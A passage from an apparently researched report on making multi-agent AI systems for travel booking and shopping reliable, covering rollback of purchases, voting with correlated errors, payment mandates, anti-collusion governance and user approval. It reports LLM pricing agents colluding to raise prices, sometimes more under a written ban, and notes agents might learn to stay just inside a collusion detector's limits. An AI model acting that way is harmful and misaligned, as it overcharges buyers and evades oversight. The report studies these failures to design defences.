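The traveller now has a flight and nowhere to stay. Erasing the flight from the shared record won't help, because she has already paid the airline. The ledger in Bui and colleagues' system can return to an earlier state, but this only undoes entries in a plan.

Undoing a purchase requires another action in the outside world. The standard method, which database researchers call a saga, pairs every step with a compensating step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If the third step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the second and then the first. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied this method to teams of language-model agents. Its system also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out which other steps a cancelled flight affects.

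Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave less of the recovery to a language model. Their software logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, in this case another room for at most $650. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and cancels each booking, starting with the ones that depend on others. It finds the flight's confirmation number in the log, so no agent has to remember it.

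On complex problems, this method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both speed and token use than recovery methods that rely on a language model. Every problem in one of the two benchmarks could still be completed after a failure, so the researchers added cases where the right response is to give up and undo everything.

If Perera and colleagues' software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is risky for travel. A flight search has no compensating action, but neither does buying a ticket that can't be cancelled. A safer default would treat any payment without a known way to undo it as permanent and ask the traveller before making it.

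The order of purchases can matter more than the recovery software. Suppose one in 20 hotel bookings fails and no other room is available. If the software buys a non-refundable $850 flight before booking the hotel, travellers lose an average of $42.50 per trip. If it first reserves a room with free cancellation and the flight purchase then fails, the traveller can cancel the room at no cost.

Cancelling is hardest when several agents are active at once. While one agent cancels the flight, another may be ordering a car to meet it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. It also describes rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting.

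### Checking a claim at its source

A shared record would not have stopped the wrong hotel date from spreading, because the hotel agent would have entered Wednesday in it. The remedy is to check the ticket again, much as rereading the original page helped the teams that Zhou and colleagues tested. The defence in *From Spark to Fire* similarly compares claims with a record of where they came from.

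Agents can make such checks easier by attaching a source to each fact. An orchestrator that received the same hotel date twice could then see that both copies came from one guess. The labels make every message a little longer, and no published experiment seems to have isolated their effect on a travel or shopping team. A model could also invent a source, so it would be safer for the software to attach the page address and the time of reading.

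An orchestrator can also go back for a detail that a message left out. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) models a coordinator that receives short reports from specialists and can query a source when the reports leave a decision open. This is especially useful when a request changes late. For example, if the traveller mentions at the end that she needs a step-free room, the hotel agent's earlier message probably won't cover it. But the coordinator has to notice that something is missing, and a message that gives the wrong date with no sign of doubt has no obvious gap.

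### What voting can fix

Majority voting can also catch errors, and Patel and colleagues make the strongest claims for it. Their Six Sigma Agent splits a job into small tasks, gives each task to five cheap models and adds more models, up to 13, when the vote is close. They report 3.4 errors per million tasks, compared with 50,000 for one cheap model. They also report that the system costs 80% less than using expensive models and that running five models in parallel takes 47% longer than running one.

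The figure of 3.4 errors per million doesn't appear to be a count of observed errors. According to an appendix, the error rates come from the binomial formula, assuming that each model is wrong 5% of the time and that the errors are independent. For a majority vote of 13, that formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4. Measuring a rate this low would require checking millions of tasks.

Independence is the weak point. Patel and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the models always fail together. They also give an upper limit on the error rate of a vote when the correlation is ρ and each model is wrong with probability *p*:

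(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × *p*

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives another formula. Measured by how much the vote count varies, *N* correlated voters are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies both formulas to 13 voters that are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Voters | Measured correlation | Equivalent independent voters | Upper limit on errors per million |
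|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.42 | 2.2 | 21,000 |
| One model with more varied output | 0.18 | 4.1 | 9,000 |
| Models from different families | 0.08 | 6.6 | 4,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true error rates could be lower. But the limit is at most 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues put the tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for 11 voters, apparently because they rearranged their formula incorrectly.

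Their tests also suggest that errors cluster on hard tasks. If errors were independent, two or more of the five models would be wrong on about 2.3% of tasks, but about 11% of the votes were contested. In some of those votes, the models may have only worded correct answers differently. The researchers accept that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share.

Other studies suggest that shared errors are common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote often missed the right answer even though at least one model had it for 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models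 from the same developer. A firm that picks the most accurate models for its vote may therefore get more shared errors than it expects.

Voting is still reasonable for small questions with one right answer, such as when a flight lands, if the voters read different sources. It can't help when they all read the same outdated page, and it is less useful for choosing a hotel, where there may be no single right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of only counting their answers. An auditor could then side with the one agent that had read the ticket, even if the others disagreed.

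### Waiting for more offers

One remedy for first-proposal bias is to stop the agent from accepting any offer until several have arrived or a deadline has passed. The market could enforce this by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together, which would also remove the reward for answering first.

The benefit of each extra offer shrinks quickly. In the earlier example, where suitable plates of flautas cost $11 on average with a standard deviation of $1, the best price would be about $10.44 after two offers, $10.15 after three and $9.46 after ten. A rule that waits for three offers gets more than half of the saving from waiting for ten.

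No published experiment seems to have tested such a rule on language-model shopping agents. Microsoft's simulated market would suit a test, but the test should let sellers adapt to the rule. A seller could make offers that expire before the deadline, or submit three offers under different names to fill the quota. The shopper could also lose the last room in Lisbon while her agent waits.

Better evidence supports changing the search results. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, every model served its customers better with three results than with 100. A shopper loses little from a short list if the three results suit her request, but the list gives more power to whoever chooses them. In Affonso's simulation, a platform that ranked products by payment harmed shoppers considerably. A shopper's agent could reduce its own position bias by comparing the same offers in several random orders and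 choosing the one that wins most often. This would multiply the computation needed for each decision, and the agent still couldn't consider a product that the platform left out.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment mandates deal with the separate question of whether the shopper authorised the purchase. The best-known example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. A mandate is a digital document with a cryptographic signature, and changing the document invalidates the signature. In Google's original design, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular items at a particular price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy later, without her, signs an "intent mandate" that sets limits on the purchase.

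Suppose a shopper signs an intent mandate for a used folding bike at no more than $70. If she later denies asking for one, the seller can show that her key signed those terms. If the agent pays $90, the mandate shows that it exceeded its authority. A mandate can therefore help settle some disputes that worry shops, such as complaints from customers who have forgotten an order.

The shopper's signature can't show that the agent chose well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the same broken bike sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another, and both prices would fit the $70 limit. The signature also doesn't show whether the agent compared other bikes, whether the seller described this one honestly, whether a hidden instruction on the page influenced the choice, or whether the shopper understood what she signed.

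More precise mandates would help a little. If the mandate said "a folding bike in working order", buying the broken one would violate it, provided someone could verify the bike's condition. The agent could also sign a list of the offers it received, as evidence that it had shopped around. No published experiment seems to have tested whether mandates change the quality of agents' purchases. Mandates may even make shoppers worse off in one respect, because a valid signature gives the seller a stronger case for refusing a refund.

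### Making high prices less profitable

Telling pricing agents not to collude has not worked well. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of agents repeatedly decided how much of two products to supply. The researchers used six pairings of models and ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban in the agents' instructions, and rules that software enforced through a "governance graph".

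The governance graph is a public rulebook that lists the states a seller can be in and what moves it from one to another. A seller starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can return to active if its behaviour improves. One program looks for suspicious patterns, such as each seller taking over one product, and another applies the penalties. The three levels of fine take 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The agents receive a notice of their current status before each decision.

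The penalties are meant to satisfy a simple condition:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns a seller an extra $100 a round and the software penalises it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200 to cancel out the gain on average.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
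| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Sellers' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph lowered the average score in all six pairings, but it relied on frequent enforcement. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run.

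The collusion score measures only how far the sellers divided up the products. Two sellers that each supplied half of both products but held back output would get a low score, although buyers would still pay too much. The lower profits don't show whether buyers gained, since fines may account for part of the drop. The detector relied partly on the same measures as the score, and the researchers accept that agents might learn to stay just inside its limits. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated notices.

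Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the price-setting market from Fish and colleagues. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's profit according to how much it had overcharged so far and how likely a regulator would be to notice. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. The third added another seller, which set random prices around the competitive level.

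| Remedy | Average price, high-price instructions | Average price, exploratory instructions | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price, high-price instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random new seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

With the high-price instructions, the warning removed a little over half of the excess and the damages removed most of it. With the exploratory instructions, prices were slightly higher under either remedy than with no remedy, but stayed below the competitive level. Each figure comes from seven runs of one model, so the order of the remedies is more credible than the exact sizes of their effects.

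Both the damages and the new seller would be harder to arrange in practice. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula. A real company would have to be willing to enter the market and set prices the way the new seller did. The new seller also lowered prices partly through ordinary competition, since it took customers from the others.

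Hiding rivals' prices also made pricing agents compete more in the experiments by Bichler, Keppo and their colleagues. Hiding information is feasible for private data that a software supplier collects from several clients, but much less feasible for prices that shoppers need to see.

### When the user has to approve

Asking the user before paying can prevent many kinds of failure, because the user may notice a wrong date, a strange product or a price that is too high. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) adds a rule to its travel tests that requires the user's explicit confirmation for expensive or risky actions. The tests can check whether a plan includes this step, but they don't measure whether a person who reads the request would catch a mistake.

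People may stop reading approval requests if the agent sends too many. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 purchases a year, five of them wrong. If it asks for approval only before each purchase, a careful shopper might catch four of the five mistakes. If it also asks before every search and login, she may face 2,000 requests, approve them out of habit and catch only one mistake. No published study seems to have measured how approvals of shopping agents change over time, but Reid and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, among the issues that arise when people work with AI agents.

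A developer could measure the effect by planting a few harmless wrong orders among the real ones and recording how many users approve them in the first week and in the tenth. Until then, it seems sensible to ask users to confirm only payments the software can't undo, choices that break one of their requirements, and cases where the agent is uncertain. In the Christmas shopping test, the agents never asked about the deals they had called suspicious.

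An approval request that reads only "Approve $1,450 for Lisbon?" gives the traveller almost nothing to check. A better request would show the arrival time beside the hotel dates, the amount she would lose by cancelling, and the next best option. The next best option helps her most in spotting a poor choice, because without it she sees only the offer the agent picked.

### Testing the whole system before release

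Testing each agent separately would miss most of these failures, so a developer has to test the whole system, including the ledger, the checks and the cancellation steps. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. They suggest combining simulations, data from real use, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

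The Lisbon team could start in a simulated market with recorded prices. Testers would make rooms sell out after the flight purchase, corrupt a date and send an impossible budget. Next, the team could plan real trips without paying, while a human agent plans the same trips for comparison. It could then make refundable bookings under a low spending limit, and finally buy non-refundable tickets.

The number of test trips limits what a test without failures can show. If 300 independent trips produce no wrong purchase, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 trips without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Even with a failure rate below 1%, a service that books a million trips a year could make thousands of wrong purchases.

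Some failures also appear only when an agent interacts with others. A shopping agent that always prefers the same hotel causes no problem until 100 copies of it book at once, and a pricing agent may compete with one rival but settle into high prices with another. The developer therefore has to test many copies of the agent together and test it against several kinds of competitor. The developer also has to repeat these tests after each model update, because an update alone can change which products an agent prefers.
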